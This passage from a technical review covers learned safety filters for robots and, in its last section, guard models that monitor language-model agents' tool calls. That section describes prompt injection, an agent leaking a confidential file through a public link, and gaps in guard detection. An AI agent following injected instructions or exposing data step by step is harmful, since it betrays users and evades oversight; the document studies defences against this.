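Minimising this loss raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy $\pi$ would take and lowers it for actions in the stored data. The two effects cancel where the policy matches the data. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method that deliberately underestimates rewards. A safety critic needs the opposite sign because it is more cautious to overestimate risk.

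The effect is easiest to see in a small table of scores that the critic can fit exactly. If the policy chooses an action with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ and the log contains it with frequency $b(a\mid s)$, one full update gives

$$Q(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

For the left turn at B, $b$ is zero, so the score rises to the maximum the engineers allow, and the filter rejects the action, as intended.

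For logged actions, the penalty can make a dangerous action score as less risky than a safe one. Suppose a new policy goes back from B 60% of the time, compared with 50% in the log, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the value used in the experiments. The score for going back rises from 0.12 to 0.22, while the score for going forward falls from 0.18 to 0.08. With a threshold of 0.1, the filter would now reject the safe action and accept the dangerous one. The penalty has raised the average estimated risk over the policy's choices, as it should, but not the estimated risk of every action. A neural network won't follow this table exactly, but a cautious average isn't enough for a filter that checks actions one at a time.

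The method also has a theorem that bounds the chance of failure after each policy update, provided the critic overestimates risk by enough. With the discount of 0.99 and the policy update size used in the experiments, the average overestimate would have to exceed 28 in the worst case. The critic can't meet that condition because its scores are capped at 1, so the support for the method comes from its experiments.

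The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including a robot arm pushing a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot learning to walk. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Even with the limit set to zero, quite a few failures happened early on, while the critic was still inaccurate. Stricter limits made the agents learn their tasks more slowly.

If the critic is too cautious, the agent can get stuck because no action scores below the threshold. After 100 attempts, the program therefore takes the action with the lowest score, even though that score is above the threshold. The main experiments trained the critic while the agent was running, and offline data was only an optional starting point. The reduction of up to half in failures is therefore weak evidence about a critic that learns only from a log.

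### Learning only from logged actions

Another approach is to avoid querying the critic about actions missing from the data during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines this with a change in the policy that the critic evaluates. It aims to block only *dead ends*, states where failure will follow whatever the agent does. For example, a car too close to an obstacle to brake in time is in a dead end.

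To recognise a dead end, the critic has to predict what would happen if the agent did its best to stay safe. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute the risk for a recovery policy, whereas Recovery RL, an earlier system, computed it for the task policy. They compare the earlier approach to a learner driver who keeps leaving a narrow road and concludes that the road is dangerous, even though the learner could practise there with an expert ready to take the wheel.

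Their critic learns through *expectile regression*, a form of averaging that gives more weight to errors in one direction. Besides $Q(s,a)$, they train a second function, $V(s)$, which summarises the risks of the logged actions in each state:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[w\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\big],\qquad w=\begin{cases}\tau&\text{if }Q(s,a)>V(s)\\1-\tau&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\tau=0.5$, $V(s)$ is the average risk of the logged actions. As $\tau$ gets closer to 0, $V(s)$ moves towards the lowest risk among them. The target for $Q$ uses $V(s')$ instead of the score of a newly chosen action, so training never depends on the score of an action outside the log.

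In the A/B example, going back scores 0.12 with $\tau=0.5$, as before. With $\tau=0.1$, its score falls to about 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 accepts it. Going forward still scores 0.18, which is above the threshold. The critic has learned that backing away is safe, even though the robot in the logs backed away only half the time.

Zhang and colleagues trained their critic and recovery policy on two million steps. Half came from an agent learning the task without safety limits, and half from random actions, which they added because the learning agent's failures were too much alike. They kept only the last 100 steps before each violation. They then froze both parts and trained a new task policy behind them in five simulated navigation tasks, where an episode ended at the first violation. This table compares the result with Recovery RL, using the trained task policies over 500 test episodes:

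| Task | Return, Recovery RL | Return, Zhang and colleagues | Violation rate, Recovery RL | Violation rate, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| DynamicEnv | 7.5 | 20.8 | 0% | 1.8% |
| PointGoal1 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| CarGoal1 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 22.0% | 4.8% |

In PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, the critic that evaluated the task policy left the agent almost unable to do its task. The newer method greatly increased return, the total reward per episode, but its violation rate was higher in DynamicEnv and CarGoal1.

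The two systems evaluate different policies, and Recovery RL also keeps updating its critic during live training. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a version of Recovery RL that looked several steps ahead, as their own method does, but without expectile regression. It was much less cautious than the original, but it still intervened often and earned little reward. They attribute this to errors on actions missing from the data. Here, those errors seem to have made the critic too strict rather than too lax.

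The frozen critic and recovery policy were also attached to task policies that had never trained with them. In PointGoal1, an ordinary agent's violation rate fell from 75% to zero, while its return fell from 12.6 to 10.6. In CarGoal1, the violation rate fell from 73% to 2.8%, but the return fell from 16.7 to 8.2. In DoggoGoal1, the recovery policy replaced 78% of the agent's actions.

Expectile regression stops errors on unlogged actions from spreading through the training targets, but it gives the critic no data on those actions. If the task policy proposes a left turn at B, the filter still has to rely on the network's guess. A similar problem arises in states where the log contains no safe action. When Zhang and colleagues limited the recovery policy to logged actions, it became unsafe in such states. Their final version may try an unlogged action there because it might be safe, while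 the logged ones are known to be dangerous. That choice, too, relies on scores that haven't been checked against logged data.

Setting the threshold to $\gamma^H$ provably keeps an agent that starts in a safe state out of dead ends, if every dead end leads to failure within $H$ steps and actions have no random effects. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9 and failure within 10 steps, that threshold would be about 0.35. The guarantee doesn't cover the A/B robot, because going forward from B only sometimes leads to a fall.

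### Penalising unfamiliar actions twice

In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) train the agent's whole policy offline and use unfamiliar actions as training examples. Their method, FASP, penalizes these actions by raising their estimated cost and lowering their estimated reward.

FASP starts by labelling each logged action with the worst discounted cost that followed it in the record:

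$$F(s,a)=\max_{0\le t<H}\gamma^t c_t .$$

With a discount of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, an action counts as unsafe if harm with a cost of 1 follows within 13 steps. The label gives early warning without a learned target, but it also depends on what the logged policy did next. For example, a record of the A/B robot backing away would count as unsafe if the robot then returned to B, went forward and fell within those 13 steps.

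Tao and colleagues then train a generator, a network that learns to produce combinations of states and actions like those in the log. They use it to make two more sets of examples. The first contains combinations that a classifier trained on the labels classifies as unsafe. For the second, they give the generator cost and safety values outside the range in the log, and keep the results that it can't reproduce accurately. They treat poor reproduction as a sign that a result is unfamiliar.

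Training then requires the generated examples to have an average estimated cost of at least a chosen minimum and an average estimated reward of at most a chosen maximum. The limit on reward addresses actions with estimated rewards so high that the policy might choose them despite their cost. If the maximum is low enough, a short period of high reward before a failure can't outweigh the failure.

In nine simulated tasks, FASP had an average reward of 0.72 on the benchmark's scale and an average cost of 0.08, where any cost below 1 is within the limit. FISOR had the next lowest average cost, 0.25, with an average reward of 0.48. Constrained Decision Transformer had a slightly higher average reward than FASP (0.74), but its average cost of 1.11 exceeded the limit. FISOR's average cost is a little misleading because nearly all of it came from one task. Its cost was zero in most of the others,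 where FASP's main advantage was higher reward.

The price of this caution depends on how early an action counts as unsafe. Tao and colleagues varied the threshold on $F$ in three tasks, where a lower threshold means an earlier warning:

| Threshold on $F$ | CarCircle: reward, cost | PointGoal2: reward, cost | AntVelocity: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.03, 2.40 | 0.97, 4.50 | 1.21, 2.66 |
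| 0.75 | 1.00, 0.89 | 0.83, 1.13 | 0.89, 1.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.67, 0.02 | 0.86, 0.46 | 0.83, 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.62, 0.00 | 0.31, 0.13 | 0.41, 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.53, 0.00 | 0.29, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |

At a threshold of 0.50, which the main experiments used, the agent stayed within the cost limit in all three tasks. But in CarCircle it also stayed within the limit at 0.75, and lowering the threshold to 0.50 cut the reward by a third. At 0.10, the simulated ant in AntVelocity received no reward.

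FASP can only penalise the unfamiliar actions that its generator produces. It would protect the A/B robot from the ledge if its generator produced left turns at B, but a generator trained on a log without left turns may never produce one. Tao and colleagues tested FASP's robustness by training it on smaller shares of a driving dataset, and it stayed within the cost limit even with a quarter of the data. This is good evidence that the method needs relatively few records, but much weaker evidence that it can handle new situations, because a random quarter of the log still describes the same roads and much the same driving.

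## Learning safe regions in simulators and world models

A critic trained on a fixed log can only extrapolate to actions missing from it. A simulator or a world model can predict what would follow from those actions. Engineers can use these predictions to work out the safe region, which is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure if it acts as safely as possible.

### The safety value

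The calculation starts with a *failure margin* $\ell(s)$, a number that is positive in ordinary states and negative in failed ones. For a car driving towards a wall, the margin can be the distance to the wall. The *Hamilton–Jacobi safety value* $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the agent will reach from state $s$ onwards if it acts to keep that smallest margin as large as possible:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,\ell(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

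If $V(s)$ is negative, the agent will fail whatever it does. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the equivalent fixed-point equation, where $f(s,a)$ is the next state:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a}V(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

A state is therefore no safer than its own margin or the best state the agent can reach next. The action with the highest $V(f(s,a))$ is the safest one available, and a policy that always takes it serves as the fallback. The equation gives the lowest margin in a run where the agent takes the best action at every step, whereas the critics in the previous section mostly averaged over what some policy would do next.

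The equation has false solutions too. As Tayal, Tayal and colleagues point out in *V-OCBF* (2025), any constant below every margin satisfies it. A discount removes the problem, as it did in the A/B example:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a}V(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

Engineers can solve this exactly on a grid when the state has only a few dimensions. With ten grid points per dimension, a car described by three numbers needs 1,000 points, but a robot arm described by 14 needs 100 trillion. For larger systems, engineers use reinforcement learning to train a neural network that approximates $V$, but this loses the exact guarantee.

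### The gap between simulation and reality

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s straight towards a wall and has no room to steer. In the simulator it can brake at $b=5$ m/s², so it needs $v^2/2b=10$ m to stop. At distance $x$ from the wall, its safety value is

$$V(x,v)=x-\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 12 m the value is 2, so the car can stop with 2 m to spare. But if the real road is wet and allows braking at only 3 m/s², the car needs 16.7 m to stop, and the value of the same state is −4.7. Even if the car brakes at once, it hits the wall at about 5.3 m/s. A filter built in the simulator would wait until the last 10 m to brake, and the car would hit the wall at about 6.3 m/s.

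As with the friction change in the SQRL experiments, better coverage wouldn't fix this, because more runs would only make the network fit the wrong boundary more precisely. An error in the other direction does less harm. If the real road allowed 8 m/s², the car would brake earlier than necessary.

Engineers can narrow the gap with randomised simulation, in which each episode draws its own physical settings, such as the grip of the road. But suppose half the episodes allow braking at 5 m/s² and half at only 3 m/s². At 14 m from the wall, the safety value is 4 on the good road and −2.7 on the poor one, which averages to about 0.7. A network that can't tell the roads apart and learns something like this average will rate the state as safe, although the car crashes in half the episodes.

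Adversarial simulation avoids the averaging by letting an opponent choose the worst disturbance $d$ from an allowed set $D$:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a}\min_{d\in D}V(f(s,a,d))\Big\}.$$

For braking between 3 and 5 m/s², the opponent always picks 3, and the boundary moves out to 16.7 m. The car is safe on every road in that range, but on a good road it brakes 6.7 m earlier than it needs to. If the engineers extend the range to ice at 1 m/s², the car must start braking 50 m from the wall on every road, but without that extension they have no protection against ice. A component that also receives the car's recent response to the brakes can reduce this trade-off by estimating the grip, and adaptive filters go further by adjusting to prediction errors during operation.

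### Control barrier functions

A filter that only checks the sign of $V$ does nothing until the last possible moment, then takes over completely. A *control barrier function* allows gentler corrections by limiting how quickly the agent may approach the boundary. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, use a discrete-time version. The function $B$ is non-negative only in states that are not failures, and in each of those states at least one action satisfies

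$$B(f(s,a))\ge\alpha B(s),\qquad 0\le\alpha<1.$$

The agent may use up at most a fraction $1-\alpha$ of its remaining safety margin in one step. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action.

The safety value can serve as $B$. The fixed-point equation implies that $V(s)$ is never higher than the value of the best next state, so a safe agent always has an action that keeps $V$ from falling.

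In the car example, the filter uses the simulator's value as $B$, with steps of 0.1 seconds and $\alpha=0.95$. At 20 m from the wall, $B$ is 10 and may fall by at most 0.5 in the next step. Driving on at 10 m/s would reduce $B$ by 1, so the filter makes the car brake at about 2.5 m/s². The filter starts correcting 30 m from the wall, early enough for the car to stop even on the wet road. With $\alpha=0.5$, it would start at 12 m, and the car would crash on the wet road.

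### Latent safety filters

Some failures, such as a bag of sweets spilling, have no convenient margin. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy therefore compute the safety value inside a world model. In their hardware test, a robot arm handles an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They build the filter in four steps:

1. They train a world model on recorded images and actions. The recordings contain 1,000 runs of random actions, 150 pickups without a spill and 150 with one. An encoder compresses the images into a latent state $z$, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
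2. They label by hand the images that show a spill, then train a classifier on the latent states. Its output is positive for safe states and negative for spills, and it serves as the margin $\ell(z)$.
3. They solve the discounted equation by reinforcement learning on the futures that the world model predicts. This produces a safety value and a safety policy without any further real spills.
4. At run time, the world model predicts the latent state that a proposed action would lead to. If the value of that state is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it takes the safety policy's action.

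The training isn't specific to any task, so the same filter can check a person's remote-control commands or the actions of any learned policy. Developers of guards for language-model agents have borrowed the idea, using world models to predict the result of a tool call.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested how much accuracy the filter lost by relying on images. They used a simulated car with a round obstacle, where they could compute the exact safe region. The filter wrongly rated 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 states where an exact controller could, compared with 246 for a policy that had the car's true position.

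They then removed right turns from the training data. The resulting filter rated states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. This made the filter too cautious, which is a much better error than missing a hazard.

In the second test, a simulated arm lifted a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one failed run, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they were down.

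Without a filter, the arm knocked over a red block in 18 of 50 runs. The latent filter reduced this to 10 and left no run unfinished. An SQRL-style critic in the same world model had 14 failures at a threshold of 0.1. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced failures to 11 but left 35 runs unfinished. With so few runs, 10 failures against 14 is weak evidence that the latent filter is safer, but the critic was clearly sensitive to its threshold.

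On the real robot, the researchers trained a deliberately poor policy that lifted the Skittles bag by its closed end. The filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%. About a quarter of the 15 filtered runs still had a spill, but all except one of these lost less than 5% of the Skittles. Without the filter, the policy often spilled about 85% of them. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter didn't reduce spills by blocking every action.

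### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

The filter depends on the world model's predictions, which can be badly wrong in situations the recordings rarely cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* describes a simulated car whose recordings never showed it entering one of two forbidden regions. When the world model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped out to a safe place. A safety value computed from such predictions will mark the drive as harmless.

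Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the same next latent state. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree where they don't. UNISafe measures this disagreement as

$$u=H\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\Big)-\tfrac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread. The second term removes the randomness that each network already expects, so that a familiar but noisy event doesn't count as unfamiliar. The new failure margin is

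$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

with a positive scaling constant $\kappa$. A transition with disagreement above $\epsilon$ now counts as a failure, so the safety policy learns to avoid it many steps ahead. The researchers set $\epsilon$ on held-out recordings so that few familiar transitions exceed it. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but not misses, since they have no sample of the unfamiliar situations that the robot will meet.

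The filter is very sensitive to the choice of $\epsilon$. In a car test whose recordings contained no failures, it recognised 95% of unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

They also ran 1,000 simulated trials in which an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
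|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| Latent filter, known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures cut the failure rate by a third compared with the ordinary latent filter, but the filter replaced five times as many actions. The paper reports the lowest failure rate for UNISafe, although the version in the last row, which doesn't separate unfamiliarity from ordinary noise, failed slightly less often. That version also left more than a quarter of the trials unfinished, so UNISafe is the better filter overall. Conservative Q-learning, the source of the penalty on unlogged actions in the previous section, helped much less here.

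The researchers then tested UNISafe on a real game of Jenga, using 720 recorded runs, only 90 of them failures. They replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower fell less often when UNISafe checked the actions than when the ordinary latent filter did.

The networks can all agree on a wrong prediction. If all the recordings come from dry roads, every network may predict that the car will stop in 10 m. On a wet road that looks the same to the camera, the disagreement stays low, but the car hits the wall. UNISafe also assumes that no unknown disturbance occurs.

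Another weakness of UNISafe is that it considers the average outcome of a familiar action, even if the outcome varies. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, give the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion might serve the egg neatly or flip it, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the camera may not show.

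They apply the adversarial approach inside the world model. An opponent may shift each prediction towards the worst outcome, but only within a calibrated distance of the original prediction and only to familiar latent states. Without these limits, the opponent could produce impossible accidents and make the robot too cautious to act. In their hardware test of safety filtering, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

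### Actions the critic rarely saw

UNISafe checks whether the world model has enough data, but the safety critic's training data can also have gaps. Reinforcement learning trains the critic mostly on actions chosen by the safety policy. With the bag of Skittles, that policy may never grasp the bag. At run time, the critic then has to score the grasps and lifts that a task policy proposes, which are the actions it was trained on least.

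Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues found evidence of this when they used the critic as a control barrier function and replayed an unsafe diagonal lift of the bag. When the critic had trained only on the safety policy's actions, the filter made erratic movements and the bag spilled in 20% of trials. A critic trained on an equal mix of safety-policy and task-policy runs gave steadier corrections and fewer spills.

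They also traced poor corrections to the margin. A classifier's output jumps from "safe" to "failed" with little in between, so the critic gives many different actions nearly the same score until failure is close. Their remedy is to penalise steep changes in the margin during training, which needs no extra labels. They support it with the bound

$$L_V\le L_\ell\,\max\Big\{1,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\},$$

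where $L_V$, $L_\ell$ and $L_f$ are the steepest rates of change of the value, the margin and the dynamics, and $\gamma L_f<1$. The paper concludes that a smooth value requires a smooth margin. An upper bound only shows that a smooth margin is sufficient, so the case for needing one depends on the experiments.

The robot results are fairly convincing. The researchers ran a policy with both safe and unsafe habits from three starting positions, 20 times each. Without a filter, the robot spilled the bag in 62% of runs. A filter that switched to the safety policy prevented every spill, but the robot failed to lift the bag in 62% of runs. A barrier filter without the smooth margin did no better. With the smooth margin and the mixed training data, the robot still never spilled the bag, and it lifted the bag safely in 80% of runs.

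Using mixed data requires the engineers to have the task policy before they train the critic, and the method assumes that the policy doesn't change during that training. If they later install a different task policy, the critic may again have to evaluate actions that were rare in its training data.

### What the latent state leaves out

A filter can't react to anything missing from the latent state. An encoder learns to keep what helps it predict the next latent state, which may leave out information that safety depends on. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a ball that a planner pushes through a small maze. They put a block in a random place in each episode. The block was visible in the images, but the ball's position and speed readings contained no information about it.

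They group recorded transitions with similar latent states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe transition. If cell $j$ holds $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ unsafe transitions,

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe transitions to block every recorded unsafe one. For instance, if a cell contains one unsafe push and nine safe ones, the filter must block all ten. The experiment's filters were trained classifiers, which can make finer distinctions, but even they can't separate two situations with identical latent states.

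Mootz and colleagues compared three places to use the safety labels. One design trains a classifier on the finished world model, another adds the labels to the world model's own training, and the last trains a separate encoder on the labels alone. They calibrated each filter to let through about 2% of all unsafe actions:

| Measure | Finished world model | Labels added to its training | Separate encoder |
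|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The first two encoders had discarded most of the information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter on the finished world model never distinguished the dangerous scene from the safe one, while the separate encoder's filter did so in 86% of pairs. With the separate encoder's filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, but 6% of episodes ended in contact with a wall, compared with at most 1% under the other two filters.

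Most worryingly, the first filter met its 2% limit overall but let through 15% of the unsafe actions that the block caused. An engineer who checked only the overall miss rate would have no reason to suspect this. The study covers one maze and one kind of world model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Its test with paired scenes is simple to repeat in other settings if engineers can change one hazard and keep everything else the same.

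### Learning a barrier without a simulator

V-OCBF avoids imagined futures during training altogether. It learns a control barrier function from logged steps, each consisting of a state $x$, an action and the next state $x'$. The training target is

$$y=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(x)+\gamma\min\{\ell(x),B(x')\}.$$

Tayal and colleagues do not use the best available action, because the log may not contain it. Instead, they use expectile regression, as Zhang and colleagues did for their dead-end critic, to give more weight to the safest outcomes in the log.

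At run time, the filter needs to know how a proposed action would change $B$. Tayal and colleagues train a small model of the dynamics for this purpose. The filter then finds the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the continuous-time barrier condition

$$\dot B+\kappa(B)\ge0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0)=0$. Away from the boundary $B$ may fall, but at the boundary it may not.

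In a simulated vehicle task, a policy that imitated the logs avoided the obstacle in 48.9% of episodes. Adding the V-OCBF filter raised this to 98.3%, and giving the filter the true dynamics instead of the learned ones raised it to 99.5%. Using the learned dynamics to train the barrier as well as to run the filter lowered the rate from 98.3% to 94.6%. On this task, errors in the dynamics model therefore reduced avoidance more during training than at run time. V-OCBF also had the fewest violations of the methods compared in five simulated tasks with speed limits.

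Training on real logs avoids the simulator's errors, but the barrier then depends on what the logs contain. If drivers in the log never braked harder than 3 m/s², the barrier will place the boundary at 16.7 m even for a car that can stop in 10 m. If they drove only on dry roads, the boundary will be too close to the obstacle on wet ones. Favoring the safest outcomes can also favor lucky ones, such as when a disturbance pushed a vehicle away from an obstacle.

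### Changing the constraint at run time

These filters all have a fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user change that definition by supplying an image of the outcome to avoid. In the hardware test, a robot arm sweeps candy across a table, and the image shows the candy somewhere it shouldn't be.

The margin measures the difference between the current latent state and the image's latent state, and a calibrated threshold sets the smallest safe difference. During training, the researchers draw random images from the recordings and treat each as the forbidden outcome, so the network learns safety values for many constraints at once.

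In a simulated car task, a safety filter that used the world model's own measure of similarity classified 48% of unsafe states as safe. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained an extra network to make similarity match the distance between positions, which cut the rate to 8%. A filter built for one fixed constraint had a rate of 4%, so the flexible filter was somewhat less accurate. Even so, the AnySafe safety policy kept the car safe from 92% of starting states, compared with 91% for the fixed filter.

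When the researchers replayed 30 sweeps towards forbidden regions on the real table, the sweets came too close in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. The filter also handled a region between two covered by fixed filters, none of which recognised it as unsafe.

AnySafe was tested on a narrower range of constraints than its name suggests. The extra network learned from labelled positions, so the user could choose where the sweets must not go, but could not forbid a different kind of harm, such as crushing them. AnySafe also assumes that the user's image resembles the world model's training images, which may not be true for an image of a new hazard.

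## Training guard models for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, code and messages. Its state is a long text containing the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and everything its tools have returned, whereas engineers can measure or photograph the situation of most machines in the previous sections. Whether an agent's action counts as a failure depends on a written policy and on what the user wanted, because the text has no failure margin like the distance to a wall. In an example from *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The contact list contains three people with that name, and the agent picks one without asking. The payment goes through without an error, but the agent should have checked first.

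Some of the text may also come from an attacker. In a *prompt injection*, someone puts instructions in a web page, document or tool result, and the agent follows them as if the user had written them. A guard model therefore has to judge where an instruction came from as well as what the action would do.

Harm can also build up over many steps. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they expose a confidential document.

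### Writing and labelling the records

Because real logs contain few failures, developers often have language models write the training records. *AgentDoG* controls what these records contain by starting each one from a random combination of where the risk comes from (8 categories), how the agent fails (14) and what harm follows (10). A planning model receives some tools from a pool of about 10,000 and writes a plan that specifies the step where the risk appears and whether the agent will handle it properly. Other models then write the user's request, the tool calls and the tools' replies.

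The laboratory generated more than 100,000 records this way. Automatic checks and a language-model judge rejected about 48% of the output, mostly because the text was malformed or didn't match its labels. In the safe records, the agent encounters a risk and deals with it, so the guard can't succeed by flagging every record that contains an attack. The checks also require the failure in an unsafe record to be clearly visible, which makes the labels more reliable but may remove the ambiguous cases that would be hardest for a guard to classify in deployment.

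AgentDoG gives each record one label, which is "unsafe" if any step is unsafe. This suits an audit after the agent has finished. A guard that has to stop a harmful call needs a label for each step, and it can't use anything that happens later. *ToolSafe* writes its task as

$$y_t=f(u,\mathcal{T},H_t,a_t),$$

where $u$ is the user's request, $\mathcal{T}$ the tool descriptions, $H_t$ the history before step $t$ and $a_t$ the planned call. The label $y_t$ is safe, controversial or unsafe. In the file example, a whole-record label would be "unsafe", while step labels might mark only the public link.

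### Fine-tuning on whole records

AgentDoG's training method is ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers took small general language models and adjusted them to give the correct label $y_i$ a high probability after reading record $x_i$:

$$L=-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

They then compared the results with large general models and with existing guards on three sets of agent records. One was a 500-record version of ATBench, half safe and half unsafe, whose tools did not appear in the training data. The last column shows how many of its unsafe records each model caught:

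| Model | R-Judge accuracy | ASSE-Safety accuracy | ATBench accuracy | Unsafe ATBench records caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 63.8% | 56.3% | 58.1% | 16.4% |
| PolyGuard | 54.3% | 56.3% | 73.8% | 87.6% |
| ShieldAgent | 81.0% | 79.6% | 76.0% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8% | 77.4% | 90.0% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.3% | 78.5% | 87.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 68.4% | 60.9% | 61.6% | 52.8% |
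| AgentDoG, from Qwen3-4B | 91.8% | 80.4% | 92.8% | 95.6% |

The large general models beat every guard trained on chat. Llama Guard 4 raised no false alarms on ATBench but missed five out of six unsafe records. The paper's explanation amounts to distribution shift in the guards, which learned from single prompts and short conversations and therefore often overlook an unsafe step in the middle of a long record. ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents, was more accurate than any of the general models on ASSE-Safety, which contradicts the paper's broader claim that general models beat existing guards on all three benchmarks.

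Training on agent records clearly helped. The largest gain was on ATBench, where accuracy rose by 31 points, but the same process produced both ATBench and the training data. The gains of 23 points on R-Judge and 20 on ASSE-Safety are better evidence, since other teams built those tests. The general models' ATBench scores are probably also a little too high, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the four models that helped label the benchmark.

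The laboratory also trained versions that identify what went wrong. The 4-billion-parameter version identified the source of the risk in 82.0% of unsafe records, compared with 41.6% for the best general model. It identified the correct failure mode less often, in 32.4% of records, compared with 22.4% for the best general model.

A later paper, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), reports accuracy comparable to GPT-5.4's after training on only about 1,000 examples. The researchers selected these by estimating each example's influence on the trained model. They also added failure categories for newer kinds of agent, such as destructive changes to a code repository. When they used the guard with live agents, it audited the record before the agent delivered its final response, by which time an earlier tool call may already have done the damage.

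### Judging each call before it runs

Before each tool call, ToolSafe's guard, TS-Guard, predicts whether the call is safe, whether the user's request is harmful, and whether the call is linked to a third party's attack. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that starts at 1 and falls by a third for each wrong answer. Reinforcement learning generalised better than fine-tuning on the correct answers. Rewarding all three answers also produced fewer false alarms than rewarding the safety verdict alone.

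The extra questions address a common mistake that ToolSafe found in several models, which treat an injected instruction anywhere in the history as a reason to flag whatever the agent does next. GPT-4o caught every unsafe call in the AgentDojo records, but its accuracy was only 55.7%, which means it also flagged about 62% of the safe calls. TS-Guard caught 89.5% of the unsafe calls with an accuracy of 91.7%.

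In that result, a "controversial" rating counts as an alarm. If only an "unsafe" rating counts, TS-Guard catches 52.8% of the unsafe AgentDojo calls. The same calls are labeled unsafe under both counts, so the guard must have rated more than a third of these clearly unsafe calls as controversial. A developer who lets controversial calls through would lose much of the protection.

ToolSafe also measured how similar the test tools were to the training tools. It turned each tool description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the most similar training description for each test tool. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. No test tool scored above 0.89. The average was 0.82 for AgentHarm, 0.79 for AgentDojo and 0.76 for Agent Security Bench (ASB), using the closer of the two training sources in each case.

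The comparison of tool descriptions was meant to check that test examples had not leaked into the training data, but it also gives a rough measure of distribution shift. It was a poor guide to accuracy. TS-Guard did worst on AgentHarm (84.8%), whose tools were most similar to those in the training data, and best on ASB (95.0%), whose tools were least similar. The likely reason is that about 70% of the training steps also came from ASB. The test steps covered different areas of work, such as medicine instead of driving, but ASB builds its attacks the same way throughout. A test can therefore combine unfamiliar tools with a familiar attack pattern, which a comparison of tool descriptions won't detect.

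### A guard for household robots

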